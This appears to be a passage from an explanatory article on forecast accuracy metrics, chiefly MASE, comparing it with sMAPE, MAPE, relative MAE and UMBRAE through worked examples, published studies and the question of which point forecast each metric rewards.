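The same imbalance can affect training. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) studies neural networks trained on large collections of series. Many of these networks rescale their inputs but convert their predictions back to the original unit before calculating the training error. If one series is divided by 10 and another by 1, the same scaled error then produces a gradient ten times larger for the first series under absolute error, and a hundred times larger under squared error.

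Stepka and colleagues proved that calculating the error on the scaled values removes this effect, whatever positive constant multiplies each series. In pretraining tests on four network designs, the change lowered MASE in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 18.8% on the forecasting benchmark GIFT-Eval. MASE somewhat favours this method because both stop large-valued series from dominating. But the result shows that the choice of unit can affect what a model learns as well as how it scores.

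### Why the unit and the zero point cancel

Converting a quantity to another unit multiplies every value by a constant $a$, and moving its zero point adds a constant $b$. Suppose both happen at once, so that each past value, true value and forecast $x$ becomes $ax+b$, with $a$ not zero. The error of a forecast becomes

$$|(ay+b)-(a\hat{y}+b)| = |a|\,|y-\hat{y}|,$$

and each change in the training series becomes

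$$|(ay_t+b)-(ay_{t-1}+b)| = |a|\,|y_t-y_{t-1}|.$$

The subtraction has removed $b$ from both. MAE and $Q$ are each $|a|$ times as large as before, so

$$\frac{|a|\,\mathrm{MAE}}{|a|\,Q} = \frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{Q}.$$

The temperature example gives these results:

| Data | Training series | $Q$ | Each error | MASE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees Celsius | 10, 12, 11, 15, 13 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.89 | 7.2% |
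| Thousandths of a degree | 10,000, 12,000, 11,000, 15,000, 13,000 | 2,250 | 2,000 | 0.89 | 7.2% |
| 100 added to every value | 110, 112, 111, 115, 113 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.9% |
| Degrees Fahrenheit | 50, 53.6, 51.8, 59, 55.4 | 4.05 | 3.6 | 0.89 | 3.1% |

MASE therefore works on Stevens's interval scales, such as calendar dates and temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where percentage errors don't make sense. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) likewise notes that shifting the data changes sMAPE but not MASE, and that rescaling changes neither.

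Castle and colleagues also estimated the expected scores of a one-step-ahead naive forecast. If the values scatter independently around a fixed mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected MASE is about 1, whatever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are, while the expected sMAPE is about $56\sigma/|\mu|$ per cent on the 0 to 100% scale. (Their formula has 113 because they use the 0 to 200% scale.) With a standard deviation of 10, the expected sMAPE is 5.6% for a mean of 100 and 0.56% for a mean of 1,000, although the second series is no easier to predict.

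The proof covers only conversions of the form $ax+b$, and the evaluator has to convert the training series along with the forecasts. If the forecasts are in metres and the training series is in kilometres, MASE comes out 1,000 times too large. Other transformations can change the score. For example, converting a car's fuel use from litres per 100 kilometres to kilometres per litre involves taking a reciprocal, so equal steps on one scale are unequal on the other. Taking logarithms has a similar effect.

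### What a score of 1 means

*Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains that a scaled error below 1 means the forecast's error is smaller than the naive forecast's average error on the training data. A model can have a MASE below 1 without beating the naive forecast on the test data, because MASE divides the model's test error by the naive forecast's training error. In the temperature example, the naive forecast repeats the last known value, 13°C, for both days and misses by 3 degrees and 1 degree. Its average error is 2 degrees, the same as the model's, so both have a MASE of 0.89.

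A score above 1 can also mislead, because a method can score well above 1 and still beat repeating the last value. The textbook chapter forecasts the Dow Jones share index for 42 trading days, using the 250 days up to 15 July 1994 as training data. Repeating the last value gives an MAE of 54.4 points and a MASE of 3.32, while extending the average past trend gives 45.7 points and 2.79. Dividing MAE by MASE shows that $Q$ is about 16.4 points. This is the index's average change in a single day, whereas most of the forecasts are for several weeks ahead.

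Hyndman and Koehler interpret a MASE of 2 on the M3 data as errors about twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors in the training period. This interpretation is precise but hard to explain to a business audience, which *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* gives as a reason why MASE appears mostly in research.

The simplest safeguard is to report the naive forecast's own MASE over the test period. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) does this for monthly series, scoring the naive forecast as a competing method by dividing its mean absolute error in the test period by its mean absolute error in the earlier data.

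*A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) divides a model's MASE by that of a naive forecast over the same test period and calls the result "MASE" throughout. A value of 1 in that paper does mean a tie with the naive forecast. In the temperature example, the ratio would be 1.00 instead of 0.89. On a single series, $Q$ cancels, leaving the model's MAE divided by the naive forecast's MAE.

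### Comparing hourly, monthly and yearly data

Two errors can be in the same unit and still be hard to compare. Suppose a reservoir's water level changes by an average of 2 cm between hourly readings and 40 cm between monthly readings. A forecast for the next hour misses by 4 cm, and a forecast for the next month misses by 20 cm. The hourly forecast has one-fifth the absolute error, but its MASE is 2 because it missed by twice the average hourly change. The monthly forecast has a MASE of 0.5 because it missed by half the average monthly change.

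sMAPE doesn't fix this. If the water is about 30 metres deep, the two forecasts score 0.07% and 0.33%, so the hourly one still looks five times better. Depth has little to do with how far the level moves between readings. $Q$ measures that movement directly, which is why MASE can compare data of different time resolutions.

In a random walk, the average absolute change between observations depends on how far apart they are. If the steps are independent with mean zero, the variance of the total change over $k$ steps is $k$ times the variance of one step. The standard deviation therefore grows with $\sqrt{k}$, and so does the average absolute change if the steps follow a normal distribution. If the Dow Jones index behaved this way, an average absolute daily change of 16.4 points would imply an average absolute monthly change of about 75 points, assuming 21 trading days in a month. A forecast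 that missed by 16.4 points would then have a scaled error of 1 on daily data and 0.22 on monthly data.

Many series don't follow that rule. A quantity that fluctuates around a fixed level can drift only so far from it, so its average yearly change may be barely larger than its average monthly change. MASE needs no such rule because the evaluator calculates $Q$ from each series's own past.

The fourth Makridakis competition (M4) required this kind of comparison. According to the breakdown by Castle and colleagues, its 100,000 series included 23,000 yearly, 48,000 monthly and 414 hourly series, and the shortest yearly training series had 13 values. A plain average of the absolute errors would have mixed hourly changes with yearly ones and combined unrelated units.

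### The seasonal version and the choice of lag

Repeating the last value is a poor forecast for anything with a regular cycle, such as ice-cream sales or electricity demand. The seasonal naive forecast instead repeats the value from one full cycle earlier. If a cycle contains $m$ observations, the scale becomes

$$Q_m = \frac{|y_{m+1}-y_1|+|y_{m+2}-y_2|+\dots+|y_T-y_{T-m}|}{T-m}.$$

The lag $m$ is 12 for monthly data with a yearly cycle and 24 for hourly data with a daily cycle. Setting it to 1 gives the original version. The invariance proof still holds, because each term is again a difference between two past values.

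*Evaluating forecast accuracy* applies this version to Australia's quarterly beer production, where $m$ is 4. The training data run from 1992 to 2007, and the forecasts cover the next ten quarters. The scale is about 14.3 megalitres.

| Forecast | MAE, megalitres | MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quarter of the last known year | 13.4 | 3.17% | 0.94 |
| Average of all past quarters | 34.8 | 8.28% | 2.44 |
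| Last known quarter | 57.4 | 14.18% | 4.01 |

MAPE makes the best of the three Dow Jones forecasts look much better than the best beer forecast, at 1.18% against 3.17%. MASE reverses the order, with 2.79 for the index and 0.94 for beer. The index stood at around 3,900 points, so even an error that was large compared with its usual changes was a small percentage. But the MASE comparison isn't entirely fair either, because it scales the errors of index forecasts up to 42 days ahead by one-day changes.

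Changing $m$ can change a score a lot even when the forecasts stay the same. For example, a town's electricity demand might rise by 5 megawatts an hour from midnight to noon and fall at the same rate from noon to midnight, with demand 2 megawatts higher at every hour on every other day. A model's forecasts miss by an average of 4 megawatts.

| Lag $m$ | Naive forecast | $Q_m$, megawatts | The model's MASE |
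|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as one hour ago | 5 | 0.8 |
| 12 | Same as twelve hours ago | About 30 | 0.13 |
| 24 | Same as this hour yesterday | 2 | 2 |

The model seems slightly better than the baseline with a lag of 1, but with a lag of 24 its errors are twice those of a baseline that repeats the demand at the same hour the day before. A lag of 12 makes the model look very good, but only because the baseline uses midnight's demand to predict noon's. The same lag is sensible for monthly data, where it means the same month of the previous year.

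Published scores use different lags $m$, even on the same data. The M4 organisers set $m$ to 1 for yearly, weekly and daily series, 4 for quarterly, 12 for monthly and 24 for hourly ones. Castle and colleagues, who entered the competition, learned these values only after it ended. *LSTM-MSNet* (2019) scales the M4 hourly series with a lag of 168, so its baseline forecast is the value from the same hour of the previous week. *The Complexity Router* (2026) uses a lag of 7 for the daily series and warns that its scores are therefore not comparable with those from the competition.

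The scale also depends on the past data used to calculate it. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses a lag of 168 for hourly data and recalculates the scale for each context window, the past data that the model receives before a forecast. The same absolute error can therefore give different scaled errors at different times of year. In *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), $m$ depends on the frequency of the data, but the scale switches to one-step changes if a series is one cycle or shorter, so short and long series can have different baselines within the same benchmark.

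*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* concludes that scaled errors are not comparable across series or datasets if their baselines differ. MASE is therefore "scale-free" only in the sense that it has no unit, and a reader still needs to know the lag and the training data to interpret a score.

### Hyndman and Koehler's case for MASE

When Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in 2006, they rejected every measure used in the first and third Makridakis competitions, mainly because, they argued, existing measures break down on ordinary data. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* applies four simple methods, including the historical average and the naive forecast, to three real series and calculates a range of error measures for each. The series are monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers, monthly returns on Walt Disney shares, and series N0472 from the M3 competition.

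Many of the results were infinite or undefined. The lubricant and Disney series contain zeros, and the Disney returns are sometimes negative. N0472 has equal consecutive values, so the naive forecast has no error at those points, and any measure that divides by that error fails. MASE was the only measure in the comparison that worked for all three series. Hyndman and Koehler stress that such data are common, especially in records of products that sell only occasionally.

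An example shows where each measure fails. Suppose a product of that kind had monthly sales of 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 3 containers. The absolute monthly changes add up to 9, so their mean, $Q$, is 9/6 = 1.5. The product then sells nothing for two months, and a model forecasts 0.5 containers for each month.

- MAPE divides by zero in both months.
- sMAPE is 100% in both months, as it would be for a forecast of 500.
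- The relative absolute error is 0.5/3 = 0.17 in the first month, when a forecast of no change would have missed by 3. In the second month, that forecast would have been exactly right, so the division is by zero.
- MASE is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, and for a forecast of 500 it would be 333.

The relative absolute error and MASE both compare a model with a naive forecast, but they use different naive errors. The relative absolute error divides the model's error by the single naive error at the point being forecast. Hyndman and Koehler point out that these ratios have an undefined mean and infinite variance, so averaging more of them may not give a stable result.

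Evaluators could avoid this by dividing the model's MAE over the test period by the naive forecast's MAE over the same period. But this requires several forecasts for each series. With only one, the ratio is a relative error again, so the method can't assess accuracy on a single series at one horizon, such as three months ahead.

Calculating the divisor from the training data avoids both problems. The training data usually contain many absolute changes to average, even if the test contains only one value, and with a lag of 1 the average is zero only if the series never changed. The divisor is also the same for every model, unlike sMAPE's. But the evaluator has to assume that past changes are a fair scale for judging future errors, which isn't always true.

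Hyndman and Koehler called MASE "the best available measure of forecast accuracy" and proposed scaled errors as the standard. According to *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026), the first forecasting competition to use MASE was the Tourism competition, which had 1,311 monthly, quarterly and yearly series on tourism demand. The later M5 competition used a squared version of MASE, which divides squared errors by the average squared change in the training data and takes the square root of the mean.

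### Testing whether a difference is more than chance

Even if two models are equally good in the long run, one will nearly always have a lower average error on a given set of forecasts. Forecasters often check whether such a difference could be due to chance with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2016) supports Hyndman and Koehler's proposal by arguing that MASE, unlike several rival measures, fits this test.

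The test starts with the difference between the two models' scores at each point, $d_t = l_{1,t}-l_{2,t}$, where $l$ could be the absolute error or any other measure of loss. The test statistic divides the average difference by an estimate of that average's standard deviation:

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\hat{\sigma}_{\bar{d}}}.$$

If the models are equally accurate, this should follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so fall outside about ±1.96 5% of the time. The result depends on the central limit theorem, which requires the scores to have a finite mean and variance.

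Absolute scaled errors meet this condition whenever absolute errors do, because scaling only divides them by a constant, $Q$. On a single series, the two give the same test result, since $Q$ divides both $\bar{d}$ and its standard deviation and cancels. Relative errors can fail the condition because their divisors can come very close to zero. Franses makes the same objection to MAPE and sMAPE.

To check this, Franses generated series of 2,000 values, each the sum of two equally important random influences and some noise. One model used only the first influence and the other used only the second, so neither had an advantage. Each made 1,000 one-step forecasts, and Franses repeated the procedure 10,000 times. The test statistic followed the expected normal distribution for squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors, but was far from it for relative, percentage and symmetric percentage errors.

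The objection to sMAPE depends on the formula. Franses divides by the absolute value of the sum of truth and forecast, as Makridakis did in 1993, so the scores have no upper limit. Scores from the 0 to 100% version always have a finite mean and variance. The simulated values also averaged zero, which is the worst case for any percentage measure. For positive quantities well away from zero, such as river lengths, MAPE would be much less likely to interfere with the test.

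## Where scaling by a naive baseline misleads

MASE uses past changes in a series to estimate how hard the new values are to predict. When that estimate is wrong, the score can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the model.

### A history that barely moves

Suppose a city's bus fare was £2.00 for twelve months and £2.10 for the next twelve. The fare changed only once in 23 monthly steps, so the average change, $Q$, is 10p divided by 23, or about 0.43p. The fare then stays at £2.10, but a model forecasts £2.15. Its error is 5p, only 2.4% of the fare, yet its MASE is 11.5. If nine other series each score 0.8, adding this one raises the average from 0.8 to 1.87. If the training data covered only the second twelve months, $Q$ would be zero and the score undefined.

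Few evaluators would want one bus fare to count for more than nine other series combined, even though its high score is partly deserved. Repeating last month's fare would have been exactly right, so the model failed at an easy task. Defenders of MASE don't worry much about the undefined case, and Chen and colleagues, who criticise the metric on other grounds, call a history of identical values "irrelevant".

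Short histories make this more likely, since a few observations can vary little by chance. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, studied monthly sales forecasts for 412 household and personal-care products from a European manufacturer. The sales histories varied widely in length, and some scaled errors were extremely large in short series where the naive forecast had a small average error.

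An evaluator can avoid tiny divisors by dividing every error by one constant shared across the dataset, but then the series with the largest numbers dominate the average, as they do with MAE.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

In its original form, MASE uses one-step changes as the scale even when the model forecasts a year of monthly values. On a random walk with normally distributed steps, where average changes grow with the square root of the time between observations, the naive forecast's own expected scaled error at step $h$ is about $\sqrt{h}$. Its average over twelve steps is

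$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3}+\dots+\sqrt{12}}{12} \approx 2.44.$$

Repeating the last value is the best possible forecast for such a series, so no forecasting method can have an expected score below 2.44. If the values instead scatter independently around a fixed mean, the naive forecast scores about 1 at every horizon, and always forecasting the mean scores about 0.71. A MASE of 1.5 is therefore well below the best possible expected score on the first series, but worse than the naive forecast's typical score on the second.

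Real data show the same effect. Chen and colleagues rescored 22 methods from the third Makridakis competition, along with the naive forecast, on the first six forecasts for each of the 3,003 series. The naive forecast had a MASE of 2.13, and the best method, Theta, had 1.74. All 22 methods scored well above 1, but 21 of them beat the naive forecast.

Averaging over horizons also gives distant forecasts more weight. On a random walk, the twelfth step contributes about 3.5 times as much as the first to the naive forecast's score. Hyndman and Koehler's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* avoids this by plotting MASE separately for each horizon.

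Another remedy is to divide each $h$-step error by the average $h$-step change in the training data. This brings the naive forecast's expected score on a random walk back to about 1 at every horizon. But it needs more history, because a series of 13 values contains only seven six-step changes, and those overlap.

### When the past stops being a guide

Suppose a share price moves by an average of £1 a day in a calm year and £4 a day in the turbulent years that follow. In the first turbulent year, a model's one-day forecasts miss by an average of £3. With the calm year as training data, its MASE is 3, which looks bad, although the naive forecast would score 4 over the same period. A year later, the training data cover one calm year and one turbulent year, so $Q$ is £2.50. The same £3 error now scores 1.2, although neither the model's skill nor the difficulty of the task has changed.

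A trend can distort the score in the other direction. Imagine two products whose monthly sales contain the same random noise, and a model that predicts everything except the noise, so its average error is 2 units. The first product's sales are otherwise flat and change by about 2.8 units a month on average, so the model scores 0.71. The second product's sales grow by 10 units a month, so the average change is about 10 and the model scores 0.20. The model looks more than three times as good on the second product only because the naive forecast ignores the trend. If the growth stops just as the test begins, the divisor stays at 10 and even the naive forecast scores about 0.28.

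Chen and colleagues state the condition behind these examples, which is that the changes from one period to the next must be stationary, meaning that they behave the same way throughout the series. They also show the effect of using a single scale for a series that grows quickly, the Fibonacci numbers from 2 to 144. One forecast is 20% too high at every point. The other makes the same absolute errors in reverse order, so it misses the first value by 1,440% and the last by less than 0.3%. MASE gives both forecasts the same score. That would be correct for temperatures or dates, where a percentage of the value is meaningless, but for a company's revenue most people would prefer the first forecast.

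Rival measures often assume more than MASE does. Some forecasters divide the MAE by the mean of the series, and Davydenko and Fildes cite Hyndman's objection that this needs a stable mean, which data with trends or seasons don't have. MASE needs only the changes to be stable. An unsuitable $Q$ doesn't alter the ranking of models on a single series, but it can mislead anyone who compares a score with 1, with last year's score or with the score on another series.

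### Baselines that are too easy to beat

Suppose a shop's weekly sales alternate between 10 and 20. The naive forecast is wrong by 10 every week. A model that always forecasts 15 is wrong by 5 and has a MASE of 0.5, even though it misses the obvious pattern. Any other model's score would also look too good, because the naive error is so large. Changing the lag to two weeks doesn't help, because that baseline is never wrong and $Q$ becomes zero.

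*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* gives an example of a comparison with a weak baseline, though it uses MAE and not MASE. Informer, a neural network for long-range forecasting, won an outstanding paper award at a leading AI conference in 2021. In one test, it forecast hourly electricity consumption 960 hours ahead with an MAE of 0.608. This was 38% lower than the 0.982 of ARIMA, a standard statistical method, but that version of ARIMA could not represent daily and weekly cycles. A version that included them had an MAE of 0.499, so Informer's error was 22% higher than a suitable baseline's.

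The same review also contains the best argument for keeping a naive baseline. Exchange rates behave much like random walks, so repeating the last value is hard to beat. When forecasting them up to 720 days ahead, Autoformer, another neural network, had an MAE of 0.941, compared with 0.694 for the naive forecast. The Autoformer paper left the naive forecast out of its comparison, as did many later papers that used the same data.

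Over 720 steps of a random walk, the naive forecast itself has an expected MASE of about 18, so a high MASE for Autoformer would have been impossible to interpret without the naive forecast's score for comparison.

### Averaging ratios across series

Davydenko and Fildes make a different objection, which would apply even if every divisor were sensible. They show that MASE over $K$ series is a weighted arithmetic mean of ratios:

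$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K} n_i r_i, \qquad r_i = \frac{\mathrm{MAE}_i}{Q_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of forecasts for series $i$ and $N$ is the total number of forecasts. Arithmetic means treat ratios unevenly. Halving the baseline's error lowers a ratio from 1 to 0.5, while doubling it raises the ratio from 1 to 2, so the penalty is twice the reward. Their example has two series of equal length. On one the model's error is half the baseline's, and on the other it is double. The table adds some errors that fit.

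| | Baseline's error | Model's error | Model ÷ baseline | Baseline ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Series 2 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | | | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | | | 1 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean of the two ratios makes the model look 25% worse than the baseline, but inverting the ratios makes the baseline look 25% worse than the model. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product of the two ratios, gives a tie either way.

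Davydenko and Fildes therefore propose the average relative MAE:

$$\mathrm{AvgRelMAE} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{K} r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/N}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\mathrm{MAE}_i}{\mathrm{MAE}^{b}_i}.$$

Here $\mathrm{MAE}^{b}_i$ is the error of a benchmark method on the same test data. Davydenko and Fildes (2016) describe the calculation in *Forecast Error Measures*. For each series, the evaluator divides the model's MAE by the benchmark's at the same horizon, takes the logarithm of the ratio and multiplies it by the number of forecasts. The evaluator then adds up these values, divides by $N$ and takes the exponential to get the score. If a few values are extreme, the evaluator can first drop the top and bottom 5%. A standard statistical test on the logarithms then shows whether the difference between the model and the benchmark is statistically significant.

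A score below 1 now means that the model beat the benchmark on average, using the geometric mean. Both errors come from the same test period and horizon, so the measure also avoids the problems with distant forecasts and changing volatility.

However, the arithmetic mean is reasonable if each unit of error matters equally. In the table, the model's errors add up to 25 and the baseline's to 20, so the model is 25% worse by that standard. Proportions matter more if the two series are in unrelated units and neither baseline error is a natural unit for measuring how bad an error is.

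Geometric means can also mislead. If a model's error is 50% larger than the benchmark's on nine series but only 1% of the benchmark's on the tenth, the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.91, which suggests an improvement, while the arithmetic mean is 1.35. The average relative MAE also becomes zero or undefined if either method has no error on even one series.

How much the choice of measure matters depends on the data. At the manufacturer that Davydenko and Fildes studied, experts had adjusted 4,779 of the 6,882 software forecasts. The average relative MAE was 0.90, so the adjustments reduced the error by 10% on average. MASE fell from 0.96 to 0.90, an improvement of about 6%. For upward adjustments, MASE showed no change and the average relative MAE showed a 4% improvement. MAPE differed more from both measures, rising from 34.5% to 37.2% even after trimming.

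In the competition data that Chen and colleagues rescored, a small share of its forecasts put a method called AutoBox2 last of 23 by MASE, behind the naive forecast. It came sixth by average relative MAE. When they trimmed 3% of the errors to remove extreme values, AutoBox2 came sixth by MASE too, and its MASE fell from 2.15 to 1.60.

### A bounded alternative

The benchmark-based error that Chen and colleagues proposed in place of sMAPE also limits the influence of such forecasts, because it has a ceiling of 1. If the model's error at one point is $e$ and the benchmark's is $e^*$, this bounded relative absolute error is

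$$b = \frac{|e|}{|e|+|e^*|}.$$

It equals 0.5 when the two errors are the same size. The evaluator averages these values to get $\bar{b}$ and converts the result back into a ratio:

$$\mathrm{UMBRAE} = \frac{\bar{b}}{1-\bar{b}}.$$

UMBRAE stands for "unscaled mean bounded relative absolute error". A value of 1 means the model and the benchmark are about equally good. If a model's error is half the benchmark's at one point and double at another, the bounded errors are 1/3 and 2/3. Their mean is 0.5, which gives a UMBRAE of 1, the same as the geometric mean of the two error ratios.

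To test how well UMBRAE resists outliers, Chen and colleagues compared forecasts that differed only in the eighth of ten values. Making that one forecast very bad multiplied MASE by about 15 and RMSE by about 36, while UMBRAE changed less than any other measure. On the competition data, UMBRAE ranked the methods almost exactly as the average relative MAE did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and trimming the extreme errors did not change its ranking. The arithmetic mean of the relative errors at each point ranked the naive forecast first of the 23 methods, because other methods' ratios became enormous wherever the naive error was tiny.

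The ceiling has the same drawback as sMAPE's. An error ten times the benchmark's scores 0.91 and one a thousand times the benchmark's scores 0.999, so UMBRAE barely distinguishes a bad forecast from a disastrous one. If the benchmark is exactly right, every wrong forecast scores 1, however close it is.

Neither alternative can give the bus fare a score of its own. The naive forecast has no error in the test period, so the average relative MAE divides by zero. This also makes every bounded error 1, so UMBRAE divides by zero too. MASE's 11.5 is hard to interpret, but it is finite and would be larger for a worse forecast.

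### Which metric suits which series

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* includes a checklist of which metrics work on which kinds of data. The table shows the checklist's entries for four of the metrics. "Relative MAE" means the model's MAE divided by a benchmark's MAE over the same test period.

| Kind of series | MAE | sMAPE | MASE | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable counts well above zero | Yes | Yes | With caution | With caution |
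| Seasonal | Yes | Yes | With caution | With caution |
| Trending | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similar to a random walk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changing variance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden shift in level in the training data | Yes | Yes | With caution | With caution |
| Sudden shift as the forecasts begin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sudden shift during the test period | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
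| Intermittent, with many zeros | No | No | No | With caution |
| Containing outliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | With caution |

MASE copes with trends but not with sudden shifts around the start of the forecasts, whereas relative MAE copes with those shifts but not with trends. On stable or seasonal data, the naive benchmark may be too weak.

Two of the verdicts on MASE seem too favorable. MASE handles changing variance well only if the training data contain swings similar to those in the test period, which they did not in the share-price example. It is less sensitive to outliers than a squared measure because it uses absolute errors, but one bad forecast still multiplied it by 15 in Chen and colleagues' test.

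MAE does well in the checklist because it has no divisor, but it suits only series of similar size. sMAPE's good rating is more surprising, given how harshly Hyndman and Kolassa judge it. However, the checklist rates measures by the characteristics of the series, so it doesn't account for sMAPE's uneven treatment of high and low forecasts. Its verdict on MASE for intermittent data also conflicts with Hyndman and Koehler, who presented MASE as the measure that still works there. MASE is finite on such data, but because it uses absolute errors, it can favour a model that always forecasts zero.

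With enough data, the choice of metric may matter less. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* cites experiments by Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021) in which a wide variety of measures ranked the same methods best when the sample was large. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) repeats the point.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this agreement is stronger for the top method than for the rest of the ranking. Theta ranked first on five of their nine measures, including MASE, sMAPE and both proposed alternatives, and second on MAE and MAPE. But across all 23 methods, MASE's rank correlation was only 0.59 with sMAPE and −0.11 with RMSE, even with 3,003 series. The rankings agreed much more closely after trimming, so extreme errors probably caused much of the disagreement.

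Even a method agreed to be the best overall can do worse than others in some conditions. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 24 forecasting methods and found that NHITS, a neural network, was the best overall. But it outperformed classical methods only when forecasting several steps ahead, and simpler methods such as Theta did better around anomalies.

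## Which answer each metric rewards when the model is unsure

A model that is unsure of a number assigns probability to several values but must give a single answer. The best-scoring answer depends on the metric, so two models that assign the same probabilities can get different scores if one answers with the mean of its distribution and the other with the most likely value.

### The best answer depends on the metric

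Let $Y$ be the unknown true value and $S(a,Y)$ the error score for answering $a$. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, defines the best answer as the one with the lowest expected score,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[S(a,Y)],$$

where the expectation averages over the forecaster's own probabilities for $Y$. Under squared error, the best answer is the mean. Under absolute error it is the median, the value with half the probability on each side. To see why, imagine raising the answer slightly. The error shrinks if the truth is higher and grows by the same amount if the truth is lower, so raising the answer helps for as long as the truth is more likely to be above it.

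Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value. A "statistician" knew each day's exact probability distribution and forecast its mean, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had a lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But the pessimist had a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97, and a far lower MAPE. The statistician knew the distribution but reported the wrong summary of it for these two metrics. Reporting the median would have lowered the statistician's MAE to 0.86.

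Gneiting concludes that evaluators should either tell forecasters the metric in advance or ask for a particular summary, such as the median, and use a metric on which that summary has the lowest expected error. Kolassa made a similar argument in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 competition. M4's ranking combined sMAPE with MASE, which can favour different answers.

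### A fair die

The differences are easy to calculate for a six-sided die, which Kolassa and Martin (2011) used in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day* to show how percentage errors encourage biased forecasts. The forecaster knows that each face is equally likely and has to give the same answer before every roll. The table shows the expected score of each answer.

| Answer | MAE | MAPE | sMAPE |
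|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 59.2% | 46.9% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 51.7% | 29.9% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 60.8% | 23.8% |
| 3.5 | 1.50 | 71.0% | 23.5% |
| 4 | 1.50 | 81.1% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 1.83 | 109.7% | 25.8% |
| 6 | 2.50 | 145.0% | 30.6% |

MAE is lowest for any answer from 3 to 4, because every number in that range is a median. The same is true of MASE, because its divisor doesn't depend on the answer. Mean squared error is lowest at 3.5, the mean.

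An answer of 2 gives the lowest MAPE. MAPE divides each error by the true value $y$, so an error on a roll of 1 counts six times as much as an error of the same size on a roll of 6. The best answer is therefore the median after weighting each outcome by $1/y$. The six weights add up to 2.45. The weight for a roll of 1 is less than half of that, but the weights for 1 and 2 together come to 1.5, which is more than half, so the weighted median is 2. According to a summary on the blog of the software company SAS, always forecasting 1 also gives a lower MAPE than always forecasting 3.5. A business that judges its forecasters by MAPE may therefore get forecasts that are too low and run out of stock.

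sMAPE is lowest at 4. With that answer, the errors for rolls of 1 to 6 are 3/5, 2/6, 1/7, 0, 1/9 and 2/10, which add up to 1.387. The total is 1.426 for an answer of 3 and 1.547 for an answer of 5. sMAPE favours the upper end of the middle range because it flattens out for large ratios. An answer of 3 is already three times a roll of 1, so moving up to 4 adds little to the error on that roll, and the smaller errors on 4, 5 and 6 more than make up for the larger ones on 1, 2 and 3.

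It is no accident that sMAPE's best answer is a whole number. Kolassa notes in the 2026 critique of sMAPE that the metric always rewards whole-number forecasts of counts. The reason lies in how the expected score changes as the answer $a$ rises between two neighbouring possible values. If $p_y$ is the probability of outcome $y$, the slope is

$$\sum_{y<a} p_y\frac{2y}{(a+y)^2} \;-\; \sum_{y>a} p_y\frac{2y}{(a+y)^2}.$$

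At a turning point the two sums are equal. If $a$ rises further, both sums shrink, but the first shrinks faster because its values of $a+y$ are smaller, so the slope becomes negative. The turning point is therefore a peak, and the lowest expected score must be at one of the possible values.

This is harmless when the question is how many children someone has, since 2.4 would be a strange answer. It is a drawback for a shop that sells an average of 2.4 units of a product a day and needs that figure to plan its orders.

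### Skewed quantities

The die's mean and median are the same, but for many quantities they are far apart. Company revenues, for example, have a long upper tail, because a few companies are enormously larger than the rest. Kolassa, in *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, works through a distribution with this shape, the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The best answers are then

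- $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$ for squared error (the mean)
- $e^{\mu}$ for absolute error (the median)
- $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$ for MAPE.

With $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ both equal to 1, as in Kolassa's example, these are about 4.5, 2.7 and 1.0. Suppose a model has exactly this belief about a small company's annual revenue in millions of pounds. Its expected scores are:

| Answer, £ million | RMSE | MAE | MAPE | sMAPE |
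|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 5.87 | 3.43 | 197% | 38% |
| 2.7 | 6.13 | 3.06 | 113% | 35% |
| 1.0 | 6.83 | 3.60 | 68% | 47% |

A model that reports the mean has nearly three times the MAPE of one that reports £1.0 million, even if both assign the same probability distribution to the answer. The median minimises both expected sMAPE and expected MAE here, because the lognormal distribution is symmetric in ratio around its median and sMAPE penalises over- and underestimates by the same ratio equally.

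The more unsure the model is, the larger the gap and the more the choice of metric matters. The mean is $e^{1.5\sigma^2}$ times the best answer for MAPE, which is about 4.5 times in this example. If $\sigma$ were half as large, it would be about 1.45 times.

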